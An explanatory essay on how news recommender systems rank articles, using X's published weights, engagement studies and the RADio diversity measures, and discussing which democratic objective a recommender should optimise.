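# What news recommender systems should optimise for, and when changing readers' beliefs is legitimate

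## How a news recommender ranks articles, and what its objective is

A news recommender is software that selects and orders news items for a reader. Publishers run recommenders on their own sites and apps, aggregators such as Google News apply them to articles from many publishers, and social platforms apply them to whatever their users post, including news. Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*, trace research on news recommenders back more than thirty years, to *The Krakatoa Chronicle*, an early personalised web newspaper.

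Part of the case for recommenders is practical. There are far more items than anyone will look at, and readers cannot search for an event they have not yet heard of, as Stray, Halevy and colleagues point out in *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2024). An editor decides what comes first on a printed front page for everybody, while a recommender decides separately for each reader, by calculating which selection will do best on some quantity that its owner wants to maximise. This quantity, called the recommender's objective, may be predicted clicks, time spent, satisfaction, or a mixture that includes things readers never asked for.

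### From candidates to a ranked page

The "For You" feed on X, formerly Twitter, is the best-documented large example because the company has published much of the code behind it. Most recommenders follow the steps that X (2026) sets out, with variations.

The software first gathers candidates. On X, these are posts from accounts the reader follows and posts from other accounts that resemble what the reader responded to before. *A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that this step collected about 1,700 posts in the code X released in September 2025. Filters remove duplicates, posts the reader has already seen, posts from blocked accounts and posts more than 48 hours old.

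A statistical model then estimates how likely the reader is to respond to each remaining candidate in each of several ways. X's documentation of May 2026 lists fifteen such responses, including liking, replying, reposting, opening a photo and lingering over the post, as well as pressing "not interested", muting or blocking the author, and reporting the post. Recorded behaviour of this kind, from clicks and likes to time spent, is called engagement.

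The software then combines the predictions into one score by multiplying each probability by a weight and adding up the results:

score = (weight for a like × probability of a like) + (weight for a reply × probability of a reply) + …

X published its working weights on 13 August 2026. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *X shares new insights into transparency and shadowbanning* that the company presented the release as a way for people to judge "whether the system is fair". According to Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, a like had a weight of 0.5, a repost 1, a reply 5, and copying the post's link to pass it on 20. "Not interested" had a weight of −43.2 and a report −234. Each weight multiplies the predicted chance that this viewer will take the action, not a count of what other people have done. X added a note explaining this a day later, because many users thought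 one report cancelled 468 likes. Reports are on average more than a thousand times rarer than likes, so they would hardly affect the score without a very large weight. If a reader has a 5% chance of liking a post, a 1% chance of replying and a 1 in 50,000 chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score, the reply adds 0.05, and the report subtracts about 0.005.

For news, the most telling weight may be the 0.2 given to opening an external link, which is how a reader gets from a post to the article. If a reply and a link click were equally likely, the reply would count 25 times as much. Replies are presumably rarer than link clicks, so the ratio overstates the difference in practice, but a post that people argue under has an advantage over one that sends them off the platform to read an article.

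Sorting posts by score produces nearly the final order. X also multiplies by 0.75 the scores of posts from accounts the reader does not follow, lowers the score of each additional post by the same author, and moves similar posts apart. A chronological feed shows posts from followed accounts, newest first, without any prediction.

Finally, the recommender learns from what readers do. It adds each response to the reader's record, which it uses for the next round of predictions, and the pooled responses of many readers are used to retrain the model. A new system has no such record. When Higley and colleagues built POPROX, a research platform that has emailed subscribers personalised selections of Associated Press articles since January 2025, they had to train their model on a public dataset of clicks from another news service. The model uses only headlines. It turns the words of each headline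 into a list of numbers, turns the headlines a reader has clicked into another list, and scores an article by how closely the two match.

This kind of learning is limited because readers can respond only to the articles they see, so the data reflect earlier rankings as well as readers' tastes. Stray and colleagues also describe most deployed recommenders as "myopic", meaning that they predict the immediate response to the next batch of items without accounting for how weeks of such batches might affect the reader. Reinforcement learning, which trains software to choose sequences of actions that maximise a long-term reward, can take those later effects into account, but whether that is an improvement depends on what the reward measures.

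### Publishers, aggregators and social platforms

A publisher's recommender selects from a small pool of articles that the publisher's own newsroom commissioned and checked. An editor is responsible for both the article and its place on the page. Higley and colleagues note that some news organisations also hold licences that require them to serve a public interest defined in statute.

An aggregator chooses among articles that other organisations have edited. The publishers remain responsible for the text, but the aggregator decides the order and can exclude an outlet altogether.

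On a social platform the pool is everything that users post, most of it unedited, so a newspaper's report competes with jokes, rumours and strangers' opinions of the report. Platforms also have less legal responsibility for this content than a publisher would. In the United States, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects them from being treated as the publisher of their users' posts, and in 2023 the Supreme Court declined to decide whether that protection extends to algorithmic recommendations. The European Union's Digital Services Act also exempts hosts from liability for user content, under conditions, but it requires platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce systemic risks, including risks to civic discourse, and lists recommender design as a factor in those risks. Bekavac and Mayer argue that both exemptions cover users' posts but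 not the platform's own design decisions. If so, a platform could be held legally responsible for its choice of ranking weights.

### Language models as classifiers and rankers

Large language models now do two jobs in this process. One is to label items. In X's 2025 code, the company's language model, Grok, could attach thirteen annotations to each post, including topic, spam, violence, "low quality" and political inclination. According to a comment in the code, the political label is used only for metrics, and Bekavac and Mayer found no filter or ranking step in the release that used it. They still call it the most sensitive of the thirteen because the code can also count how many left-, right- and neutral-labelled posts each viewer received, and the release does not show how those counts are used. The release does not define political inclination, "low quality" or "spam", so these labels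 depend on Grok's judgement, and the rest of the system receives only the result. The rewritten code of 2026 has a separate service for this sort of classification. Such labels may already affect ranking. Mick, in *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, one user's reading of a release from late 2026, describes labels for posts that try to attract replies, which would stop predicted replies from adding to those posts' scores. Mick could not confirm that the rule is live because one switch is missing from the public code.

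The other job is the ranking itself. X's current model, Phoenix, adapts the design of an earlier version of Grok. While a chatbot's model continues a sequence of words, Phoenix uses the sequence of a reader's past likes, replies and shares to predict how they will respond to a new post. Other companies are taking a similar approach. Bekavac and Mayer quote Mark Zuckerberg telling investors that Meta was merging language models with the recommenders behind Facebook, Instagram and Threads.

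X writes that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature" from its system. That claim is about prediction, and the company still picks the weights and keeps changing them. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?*, discussing the platform's 2023 code, observed that companies often adjust such weights. By Mick's account, the weight for "not interested" has gone from −43.2 in August 2026 to −55.72. In October, IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported that X was also developing models to better predict viewing time and completed reading.

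### Five items, three objectives

An invented example shows how much the ranking depends on the objective. A city is debating a charge for driving in its centre, and a local news site must rank five items for one reader.

| Item | Chance of a click | Chance of being judged worthwhile once read | Editors' public-value rating | Clicks × worth | Clicks + 0.2 × public value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
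| Football report | 0.30 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.150 | 0.30 |
| Column against the charge | 0.25 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.100 | 0.31 |
| Explainer on the charge's cost | 0.12 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.108 | 0.32 |
| Column for the charge | 0.08 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.048 | 0.14 |
| Interview with night cleaners | 0.06 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.042 | 0.22 |

The first three columns of numbers match the three sources of data that Stray and colleagues distinguish: behaviour, surveys, and ratings by editors or paid raters. Behavioural data is plentiful and cheap to collect. Surveys can capture what behaviour does not reveal, but they reach few people, so companies train models to predict how everyone else would have answered. Facebook, for example, has asked users whether particular posts were "worth their time". Ratings are expensive to produce, so they are also limited. Sweden's public broadcaster has its editors rate each story for importance,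 public-service value and how long it will stay relevant.

If the site ranks by clicks alone, the football report comes first and the column against the charge second. Multiplying the click probability by worth gives the chance that the reader opens the item and is glad of it afterwards. Football stays first under this ranking, but the explainer moves up to second, although the reader is less than half as likely to open it as the column against. Adding a fifth of the editors' rating to the click probability puts the explainer first. All three rankings use the same predictions, so a more accurate model of the reader would not settle which order is right.

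It also would not settle whether 0.2 is the right weight. Somebody has to decide how much predicted clicking a point of public value is worth, and in this example a small change in that weight changes which article comes first. At 0.15, the football report leads again, with 0.30 against the explainer's 0.27.

On a page with room for three items, all three objectives select football, the column against the charge and the explainer. The column for the charge never ranks above fourth. Each formula scores items one at a time, so it can't account for the balance of the list. A site that wanted both columns on the page would need a separate rule that applies to the page as a whole. X's ranking model also scores each post without regard to the others, which is why the company handles repeated authors and similar posts in later steps.

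Most objectives in use are proxies for something harder to measure, and they can fail. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises a study of 715 X users, which found that posts that conflicted with a user's stated values were more likely to appear in the For You feed than posts that matched those values. People reply to what angers them, so a system that treats replies as a sign of interest will show them more of it.

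### What a feed might change, and how researchers measure it

If the site puts the explainer first, the reader's beliefs, attitudes, preferences or behaviour might change, and public argument about feeds often confuses these. A belief is something the reader takes to be true, for instance that the charge would cost a commuter £8 a day. An attitude is an evaluation, such as being for or against the charge, or warm or cold towards the people campaigning for it. A preference is what the reader would rather have, including what they would rather read. Behaviour is what the reader does, such as clicking, sharing or voting. One can change without the others, and they can conflict. Someone may learn the true cost and oppose the charge as firmly as before, or click on furious columns every day while wishing there were fewer of them. Recommenders record behaviour and infer the rest. A preference shift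 is a change in what a reader likes or chooses that is caused by what a recommender showed them. Measurement alone can't establish whether any of these changes amounts to manipulation.

Exposure diversity is how varied the items shown to a reader are, as opposed to the items available. The city site may publish both columns and still show this reader only one. Researchers can measure variety by topic, outlet or viewpoint, and the result depends on which they choose. Normative diversity bases that choice on a stated idea of democracy. Low exposure diversity is part of what people mean by a filter bubble, though the term also implies a cause.

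Affective polarization is the gap between how people feel about their own political side and how they feel about the other. It is distinct from disagreement about policy, since two people can disagree about a road charge and still like each other. Researchers usually measure these feelings with a feeling thermometer, a survey question on which people rate how warmly they feel about a group from 0 to 100. A person who gives their own party 75 and the other party 30 has a gap of 45 degrees.

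Studies use different questions and scales, so researchers often convert their results into standard deviations, which measure the typical spread of answers in a population. If thermometer answers have a standard deviation of 20 degrees, a feed that warms people towards the other side by 2 degrees has an effect of 0.1 standard deviations. If the answers follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle of the population to a position warmer than about 54 people in 100.

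There are four competing views of what a news recommender's objective should be. The first is that it should give readers what they want, as shown by either their clicks or their considered judgements. The second is that it should serve democratic purposes, such as keeping the public informed and exposing people to a range of views, even if this somewhat reduces clicks. The third is that it should reduce hostility between political groups, for example by favouring items that people on opposing sides both value. The fourth is that it should predict what will interest readers as they are, without rewarding the recommender for changing them.

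## The case for giving readers what they want

The argument for following readers' wishes begins with a claim about citizenship: people in a free society decide for themselves what they need to know. Helberger (2019), in *On the Democratic Role of News Recommenders*, works out what this would mean for software. Her article compares what different theories of democracy would ask of a recommender, and the liberal theory asks the least. (Participatory and deliberative theories expect more of citizens, and supply much of the case for ranking news by its democratic purpose.)

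In the liberal model, groups and ideas compete for support and elections settle who governs. Citizens have to know enough to vote, but between elections they may read what they like, even if that is only football. The press must still alert everybody to urgent problems and report what the parties promise before a vote, but it does not have to keep everyone informed about everything. The political scientist John Zaller called this the "burglar alarm" standard.

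Much of the model's appeal comes from doubts about the alternative. If a site doesn't follow its readers' wishes, someone else must decide what they ought to know, and editors can get this wrong. They can't see what each reader already knows. Someone who skips the explainer on the road charge, for example, may have argued about it with friends the night before. Readers also differ in education and interests, so a single selection will suit many of them badly. In a YouGov poll, only 4% of Americans preferred a social media feed with posts picked by an editorial team or appointed user.

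The model also lets a recommender give popular views more prominence. If most of the city's readers oppose the road charge and want to read columns arguing that it will fail, a liberal recommender may rank those columns higher. The model gives nobody a right to an audience and doesn't require equal space for each side, but the recommender may not exclude an opinion on purpose. Even a narrow selection can be useful, because a reader who sees mostly transport news may learn a great deal about transport. Helberger suggests that for such readers filter bubbles become "expertise bubbles".

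One objection is that a badly informed voter affects everyone else. In Helberger's liberal view, some minimum of information should reach the whole population, but not necessarily through the recommender. A publisher can put it on the common front page and treat personal recommendations as an extra, or change the balance before an election. This works less well on a social platform, where there is usually no common front page and the feed may be the only news a person sees.

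This argument holds only if the recommendations serve the reader's autonomy. Helberger describes several ways they can fail to do so. The software may ignore or misread what readers signal. Somebody may use it to steer readers against their wishes or to manipulate their political choices. Advertisers, parties or the marketing department may influence the selection, and a few companies may gather so much data that they gain power over opinion. A liberal should also be suspicious of any selection that readers can neither understand nor adjust, and should want them to be able to read anonymously. Under this model, ranking by engagement is therefore justified only if engagement is a reasonable measure of what readers want.

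### Whether engagement reveals what readers want

Economists tend to trust what people do over what they say, and call the preferences they infer from behaviour revealed preferences. They have some reason for this, because saying that you want more foreign reporting takes little effort and people like to give survey answers that make them look serious, whereas reading an article takes time. But people also look at things they would rather not have seen. Social Media Today quotes Pinterest's chief executive, Bill Ready, on the "car crash we can't look away from".

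Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested how far the two kinds of preference differ on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 American users and collected, for each user, the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten newest from accounts the user followed. Participants went through both sets in random order and said, for each tweet, whether they wanted to be shown tweets like it. People who follow angry accounts will see angry tweets whether the feed is ranked or chronological, so any difference between the two sets comes from the ranking.

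Participants liked the tweets in the ranked feed slightly better overall than those in the chronological feed, by 0.06 standard deviations, but they liked its political tweets less, by 0.18 standard deviations. They judged that the ranked feed's political tweets expressed much more anger (by 0.75 standard deviations), and said they felt angrier after reading them. Yet Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Engagement therefore seems a tolerable guide to what people want to see in general but a poor guide to what they want to see about politics, which matters most to an argument about citizens.

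These differences are modest, and the sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. People also follow accounts that the ranking has shown them, so the accounts they follow only partly reflect their own choices.

*Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), the study of 715 X users mentioned earlier, surveyed users about their values instead of individual posts. The researchers collected feeds in September and October 2024 from a sample that matched quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Each participant completed a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and personal security. A language model labelled the values that posts expressed, and the researchers estimated which values made a post from a followed account more likely to appear in the For You feed. They then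 correlated each participant's ranking of the 19 values with the feed's. A correlation of 1 would mean that the two rankings were identical, and −1 would mean that one was the reverse of the other.

| Compared with the user's own values | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values in posts from followed accounts | 0.302 | about the same | about the same |
| Values the For You ranking favoured | −0.150 | −0.229 | −0.041 |
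| Values in posts the user liked | – | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Values in posts the user reposted | – | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Values in posts the user replied to | – | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People mostly followed accounts that shared their values, but the ranking tended to favour content that conflicted with those values. Supporters of both parties thought the ranking slightly favoured their own values, so they could hardly have tried to correct it. In a replication, the result was still negative for Democrats (−0.199) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.037), so the safer conclusion is that the feed conflicted with Democrats' values and was roughly neutral towards Republicans'.

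### How an angry reply becomes a request for more

The last row of the table suggests an explanation. Likes and reposts went to posts that people agreed with, while replies were as likely to be objections as agreement. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement Epstein and colleagues recorded, but the code Twitter published in 2023 gave a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like.

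X's weights of August 2026 counted a reply ten times as much as a like, which is still enough to produce the effect. Suppose a reader has an 8% chance of liking a friend's post about an allotment and a 2% chance of writing a furious reply to a minister's announcement. With a weight of 0.5 for a like and 5 for a reply, the friend's post scores 0.04 and the announcement scores 0.10, so the reader sees the announcement first. The formula gives a predicted reply the same weight whether it will contain thanks or abuse. If the reader does reply, the system predicts more replies to similar posts and moves those up as well.

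The "not interested" button should lower the ranking of posts that readers don't want. At its weight of −43.2, a chance of about 1 in 700 that the reader would press it would lower the announcement's score to the allotment's. But the model can learn that chance only from people who press the button, and a reader who is busy arguing may never press it.

Epstein and colleagues did not test whether this loop was a cause, but say that somebody should. They had limited data on behaviour, with 961 labelled likes, reposts and replies from 149 people. About 65 of these (6.8%) were replies. They also cannot say why Democrats fared worse. In *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein told 404 Media that X may simply carry more right-wing content, or that Democrats may argue more with posts they dislike.

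X gave no formal response to the study, but Nikita Bier, its former head of product, replied on the platform, "This is no longer true." Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* reproduces his post. Bier said that in July 2026 the company had given the reply prediction a fifteenfold boost when the post came from a friend, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude, but he published no figures. He may be right, since the study's data were almost two years old by then and can't show what the present feed does. His post also supports the researchers on the point they had been unable to prove, because he wrote that the company knew "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content".

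This is also a problem for the liberal defence of popularity. A recommender may give more prominence to views that many people want to hear, but if it counts replies, a view can also gain prominence because many people strongly dislike it.

A defender of engagement could answer that arguing with opponents is a good use of a citizen's time. Someone who values tolerance may want to see intolerant posts so they can contest them, and the values study can't rule that out. Milli and colleagues' result is harder to explain this way, because they asked people directly whether they wanted such tweets. Even so, a person's survey answer doesn't obviously deserve more weight than their decision to reply.

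One way to decide is to look at how people feel afterwards. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared recommendations based on what people actually wanted with those based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to choose the first kind and enjoyed it more. But after receiving recommendations of that kind, they felt their time had been less well spent, and they were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. The paper's example is a reader who is tempted by a sensational political opinion piece but would ideally read even-handed reporting. Such wishes about one's own wishes, called meta-preferences, are important to the case for a recommender with no reason to change its readers. A newspaper that depends on subscriptions needs readers to value the service enough to keep paying for it, as well as to enjoy the articles.

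### Asking readers

If readers' behaviour is a poor guide to what they want, a platform can survey them. Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024), in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, report on a workshop of 18 people, including staff from seven large platforms. Five of the seven platforms used surveys about individual items. A commentary by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, however, finds the use of surveys as ranking signals "far from pervasive". These findings could both be true, since the workshop drew on the biggest companies.

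The main drawback is that answers are scarce and the predictions used to fill the gaps are weak. One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's real answers, and so explained about 4% of the variation. Predictions also worked better for some subjects than others. A model may be good at predicting who enjoys cat videos but poor at predicting who values a political column.

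Survey answers also depend on how the question is worded. Asking whether a post was "worth your time" sets a low bar, and most people give the post four or five out of five. Companies can also try different questions until one gets the answers they want. Former Facebook employees have said that the company chose to ask whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its other measures of misinformation. A liberal ought to be wary of this, because it uses readers' answers to justify a judgement the company had already made.

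Still, weak signals can have an effect. In a 15-day test in 2020, Facebook added predicted "worth your time" answers to its ranking of political posts, and views of misinformation fell by 12%. Later it used clicks on the small cross in the corner of each post to predict what people would dislike. Survey ratings of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3%, and highly inflammatory viral content became 8 to 10% less common. In 2021 Facebook also addressed the reply problem directly by no longer promoting political posts for their predicted comments and shares.

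Platforms might fear losing traffic. According to Cunningham and colleagues, several platforms found that at least one of their survey models was associated with better long-term retention, meaning that people kept coming back, but the companies have published little evidence for this. The evidence is better for quality scores, which rate an item the same for every reader. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but had recovered by three months. When Facebook removed some quality terms from its ranking for one group of users, they were more active after a month but less active after two years. A company that judges its ranking by tests of a week or two would miss both reversals. But these scores measure somebody's idea of quality, and they serve readers' wishes only in the sense that readers came back.

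Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked by stated preference. From the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, they kept the ten that the person most wanted to see. These were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection, but most of the improvement came from dropping tweets by the other political side and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before. The simulated feed may have had few civil posts from opponents to promote, because it drew on only twenty tweets, half of them picked by the engagement ranking. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell without any increase in like-minded content. However, readers never asked for that rule, which reflects the designers' wishes. A consistent liberal would accept the result without the tie-break, since people are free to hear mostly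 from their own side.

### Letting readers set the feed

Controls such as "see less like this", muted words and topic settings avoid the need to guess what readers want, but very few people use them. At most of the platforms represented at the workshop, the share using any control other than following was in single figures, usually a few per cent at most. Awkward design is part of the reason, since one platform raised participation as much as tenfold by making a control easier to find. Surveys of users suggest higher use. Decision Marketing's *Social media fans direct algorithms to a different beat* reports a consultancy's finding that 94% of regular users have taken action to manage what they see. That figure is self-reported and presumably counts anything a person has ever done, so it does not really contradict the platforms' logs.

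Helberger accepts that few readers may use the controls, provided that leaving the settings alone is itself an expression of autonomy. A 2021 internal Meta document, which Cunningham and colleagues cite from a court case, makes that doubtful. When users had to opt in to hiding the like counts on posts, 0.72% did so. When the counts were hidden by default, 35% left them hidden. For about a third of users, then, the outcome depended on the company's default, so it is hard to call it their choice. Organised groups can also abuse controls by using reports and blocks to push down posts they don't want others to see, so platforms have to limit the weight of such signals.

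The simplest choice is a chronological feed, and many people say they want one. In 2026 YouGov's *Frequent social media users are more likely to prefer the algorithm* found that 46% of Americans preferred chronological feeds and 26% algorithmic ones. The heaviest users preferred algorithmic feeds, by 44% to 38%, as did adults under 30 in the earlier YouGov poll, by 51% to 30%. The 2026 poll can't show whether heavy users prefer algorithmic feeds because they know best what ranking does for them, or whether they are heavy users because the ranking is good at holding their attention.

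Far fewer people act on the preference. Research on Twitter in 2022 estimated that between 1 and 10% of users had opted out of its ranked feed. The figures are not strictly comparable, because YouGov surveyed Americans in general rather than Twitter users, but the gap is wide. The liberal faces the same puzzle as before, since what people say about feeds doesn't match what they do about them.

Platforms lose engagement when they use chronological feeds. In experiments in 2020, people whom researchers moved to a chronological feed spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram over three months. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that switching people on X from a chronological to an algorithmic feed raised their engagement. It is a separate question whether people are worse off when they spend an hour less on Facebook and use it for something else. Chronological feeds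 harm readers more clearly by showing them less trustworthy posts. In the 2020 experiments, the share of posts from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, because a chronological feed drops the quality scores along with the engagement predictions.

European law gives users of the largest platforms a right to a feed without profiling, but a feed that readers choose can still be ranked. KGI's *Better Feeds* (2025), written by an expert group, calls the choice between today's default feeds and chronological ones a "false choice" and recommends ranking for what users value over the long term. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) tested a more personal version, in which people set weights on the values they wanted their feed to express. In experiments with 141 and 250 people, participants could produce feeds that reflected those values and differed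 substantially from their engagement-ranked feeds. We don't yet know how many people would do this outside an experiment. Epstein, whose team has built a browser extension of this kind, told 404 Media that such feeds could become "value echo chambers". He also guessed that many people would ask for a varied feed if they stopped to think about it, but said he had no data for this.

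## The case for ranking news by its democratic purpose

The liberal model lets people read what they like most of the time. Participatory, deliberative and critical theories of democracy expect more of citizens, and scholars of media law and journalism who start from these theories want recommenders to offer a diverse selection. *Recommenders with a Mission* (Vrijenhoek, Kaya and colleagues, 2021) follows the Council of Europe in holding that diversity is "not a goal in itself". These scholars value it for what it helps people do, such as judge a policy or understand an opponent. Without a purpose of this kind, nobody can say which differences between articles count or how much difference is enough.

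The argument also rests on the fact that no ranking is neutral. A screen has room for only a few items, so every ranking hides most of what a newsroom publishes. Helberger quotes the philosopher Alexander Meiklejohn, who thought it more important that "everything worth saying shall be said" than that everyone should speak. A publisher that has to leave things out should be able to defend its choice, and under these theories, saying that readers were more likely to click on something else is a poor defence.

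### Three models of what citizens need

In the participatory model, people govern themselves by taking part in politics, so they need to follow it, and the common good comes before what any one reader would enjoy. A participatory recommender would show the main political views in proportion to their support in society, along with plenty of background. Readers would all get the same topics, each in a form that suits them. On the city news site, everyone would hear about the road charge, some from a short video and others from the long explainer. Helberger would also include non-political items that help people think about everyday problems, and would allow a tone that stirs readers to act. If someone reads only sport, the recommender could nudge them towards a political story by making it easier to come across while leaving the sport available.

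The deliberative model is based on the idea that people form their opinions by comparing arguments, rather than starting with fixed ones. The media should therefore provide a forum that treats opposing views equally, however many people hold each one. A deliberative recommender would put the columns for and against the charge side by side and favour a calm, impartial style. Personalisation is useful here because software with a record of what a reader has seen can look for arguments that are new to them. Helberger suggests that the recommender might also tell readers where they stand on the political spectrum. She thinks public broadcasters are more likely than social platforms to build such a system.

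Critical theorists object that calm debate favours people who are already comfortable with it and hides inequalities between participants. A critical recommender would feature people whom the news usually ignores most prominently, and would treat anger and provocation as legitimate ways of speaking. It would rank the interview with the night cleaners first, especially if they have to drive to work because no buses run at that hour. Under this model, people should still treat opponents as adversaries rather than enemies, so it does not permit hate speech. Helberger doubts that the market would produce such a recommender, but thinks campaign groups and public service media could find it useful.

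The models also differ on filter bubbles. For a deliberative theorist, a feed that keeps opposing arguments from readers defeats the purpose of a press. A critical theorist might welcome a bubble in which members of a marginalised group can find each other and gain the confidence to speak in public.

### From dissimilar lists to five measures

Engineers became interested in diversity for a different reason. As Vrijenhoek (2026), in *Building normative diversity into algorithmic news recommendations*, a doctoral thesis, recounts, early recommenders produced lists so repetitive that people found them monotonous. The usual remedy is to measure the average distance between every pair of items in the list, known as intra-list distance. For a list of n items:

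diversity = 2 ÷ (n × (n − 1)) × the sum of the distances between all pairs

The distance usually depends on how few words two articles share. A page with the football report, a recipe and the column against the charge would score close to the maximum of 1, because they share almost no words. A page with both columns and the explainer would score much lower, since all three discuss drivers, traffic and the council. Yet only the second page lets a reader compare the arguments. Software that maximised this diversity score would tend to drop one column as a near-duplicate of the other.

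The formula also excludes anything outside the list, such as what the newsroom published or what other readers saw. In 2021 Vrijenhoek and colleagues proposed five measures that compare the list with such outside information.

Calibration compares the recommended articles with those the reader chose in the past, by topic and reading difficulty. Fragmentation compares one reader's list with another's. It counts news events rather than articles, so two people who read different reports of the same council vote still have that event in common. The other three measures compare the list with all the articles the recommender could have chosen. They cover how emotional the writing is (activation), which viewpoints appear (representation), and whether the people in the articles belong to a minority or marginalised group (alternative voices).

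The table gives each model's target values in the 2024 version. "Low" means the list should differ little from what it is compared with, and a dash means the model has no target.

| Measure | Compared with | Liberal | Participatory | Deliberative | Critical |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (topic) | Reader's history | Low | High | – | – |
| Calibration (complexity) | Reader's history | Low | Low | – | – |
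| Fragmentation | Other readers' lists | High | Low | Low | – |
| Activation | Supply | – | Medium | Low | High |
| Representation | Supply | – | Reflective | Equal | Inverse |
| Alternative voices | Supply | – | Medium | – | High |

"Reflective" means that viewpoints appear in proportion to how common they are, "equal" means that each gets the same share, and "inverse" means that the rarest get the most. In the participatory model, calibration is high for topic and low for complexity because a participatory recommender should take readers beyond their usual topics while keeping to a level of difficulty they can manage.

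### How RADio calculates a score

The first versions of the measures used different formulas and scales, and most ignored the order of the list. *RADio* (Vrijenhoek, Bénédict and colleagues, 2024) replaced them with a single calculation that gives a number between 0 and 1.

The first step is to find the share of each category, such as "for" and "against", in the recommended list. Readers are much more likely to see the top item than the tenth, so each item's weight is 1 divided by its rank (1 for the first, 1/2 for the second and so on).

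Q(x) = total weight of the items in category x ÷ total weight of all items

P(x) is the same category's share of whatever the list is compared with. If that is also a ranked list, such as another reader's recommendations, it gets the same weights. If it is a reading history, recent articles count for more.

The second step is to measure how far apart P and Q are. RADio uses the square root of a quantity called the Jensen-Shannon divergence. With M(x) as the average of P(x) and Q(x):

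score = √( ½ × Σ P(x) log₂(P(x)/M(x)) + ½ × Σ Q(x) log₂(Q(x)/M(x)) )

The symbol Σ means adding up the results for all categories. The score is 0 if the two mixes are identical and 1 if they have no category in common. Taking the square root makes the score a distance in the mathematical sense so, for instance, going from one mix to another by way of a third is never shorter than going directly. The score is also the same whichever mix comes first, unlike the simpler Kullback-Leibler divergence used in 2021.

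Suppose the city site has published equal numbers of columns for and against the charge, so that P is 0.5 for each side. It recommends three columns in the order against, against, for. The weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, which add up to 11/6. The two columns against the charge have 1.5 of this total, or 82%, and the column for it has 18%. M is therefore 66% against and 34% for. The first sum in the formula is 0.077 and the second is 0.090. Their average is 0.084, and the square root of that is 0.29.

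If the site moves the supporting column to the top, the same three articles score 0.04, because the weight is then split almost evenly, with 55% on that column and 45% on the two that oppose the charge. With the supporting column in the middle, the score is 0.20. Without rank weights, all three orders would score 0.14.

The score doesn't show which way a list leans. Two columns for the charge followed by one against would also score 0.29. This doesn't matter when the aim is to match a particular mix, because any departure from that mix is a failure, but it is a problem when a model requires a high score.

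Suppose 10% of the people who appear in a site's articles belong to a minority. A list that doubles their share to 20% scores 0.12 for alternative voices, while a list that leaves them out scores 0.23. A critical recommender optimised for a high score would therefore do better by excluding the people it is meant to promote. Activation has a similar problem. A deliberative site is meant to recommend calm articles, but a low activation score means only that the list is about as emotional as the site's supply of articles, which at a tabloid may be very emotional.

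The 2021 formulas for these two measures preserved the direction. The common scale makes results easier to compare but loses it. A site can avoid the problem by writing down the mix it wants and aiming for a distance of zero from that mix, as Vrijenhoek and colleagues recommended for representation in 2021.

### What the measures showed on Microsoft's news data

Microsoft's MIND dataset records which articles MSN News showed a million people over six weeks in late 2019, and which ones they clicked. Vrijenhoek and colleagues used four recommenders trained to predict clicks to rank the articles MSN had shown each person. For comparison, they also ranked articles by popularity and picked them at random. The scores are for the top ten articles.

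| Measure | Four click-trained models | Most popular first | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration (topic) | 0.57–0.58 | 0.65 | 0.66 |
| Calibration (complexity) | 0.35–0.36 | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Fragmentation | 0.88–0.90 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Activation | 0.18 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Representation | 0.12–0.14 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| Alternative voices | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.07 |
| Intra-list distance | 0.98–0.99 | 0.92 | – |

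The click-trained recommenders stayed closer to readers' usual topics than the other two. An editor who follows the liberal model of democracy would want this, while one who follows the participatory model would want the opposite. Intra-list distance was close to its maximum for all four recommenders, so it would have given an editor almost no help in choosing between them.

Other results reflect the data more than the recommenders. Fragmentation was around 0.9 even when articles were ranked by popularity, which one would expect to give everybody the same news. This is probably because each method could only reorder the articles MSN had already picked for that person, rarely more than 20. Those same articles served as the "supply" for measuring activation, representation and alternative voices, so a full list with no rank weights would have scored zero on all three, whatever MSN had left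 out.

Random selection had the highest score on every measure, but Vrijenhoek and colleagues reject the conclusion that it suits the critical model. Part of the high score is probably due to chance, because the first three items in a list of ten carry more than 60% of the weight, and three articles picked at random will seldom match the mix they came from. Random selection also does not systematically favour marginalised people.

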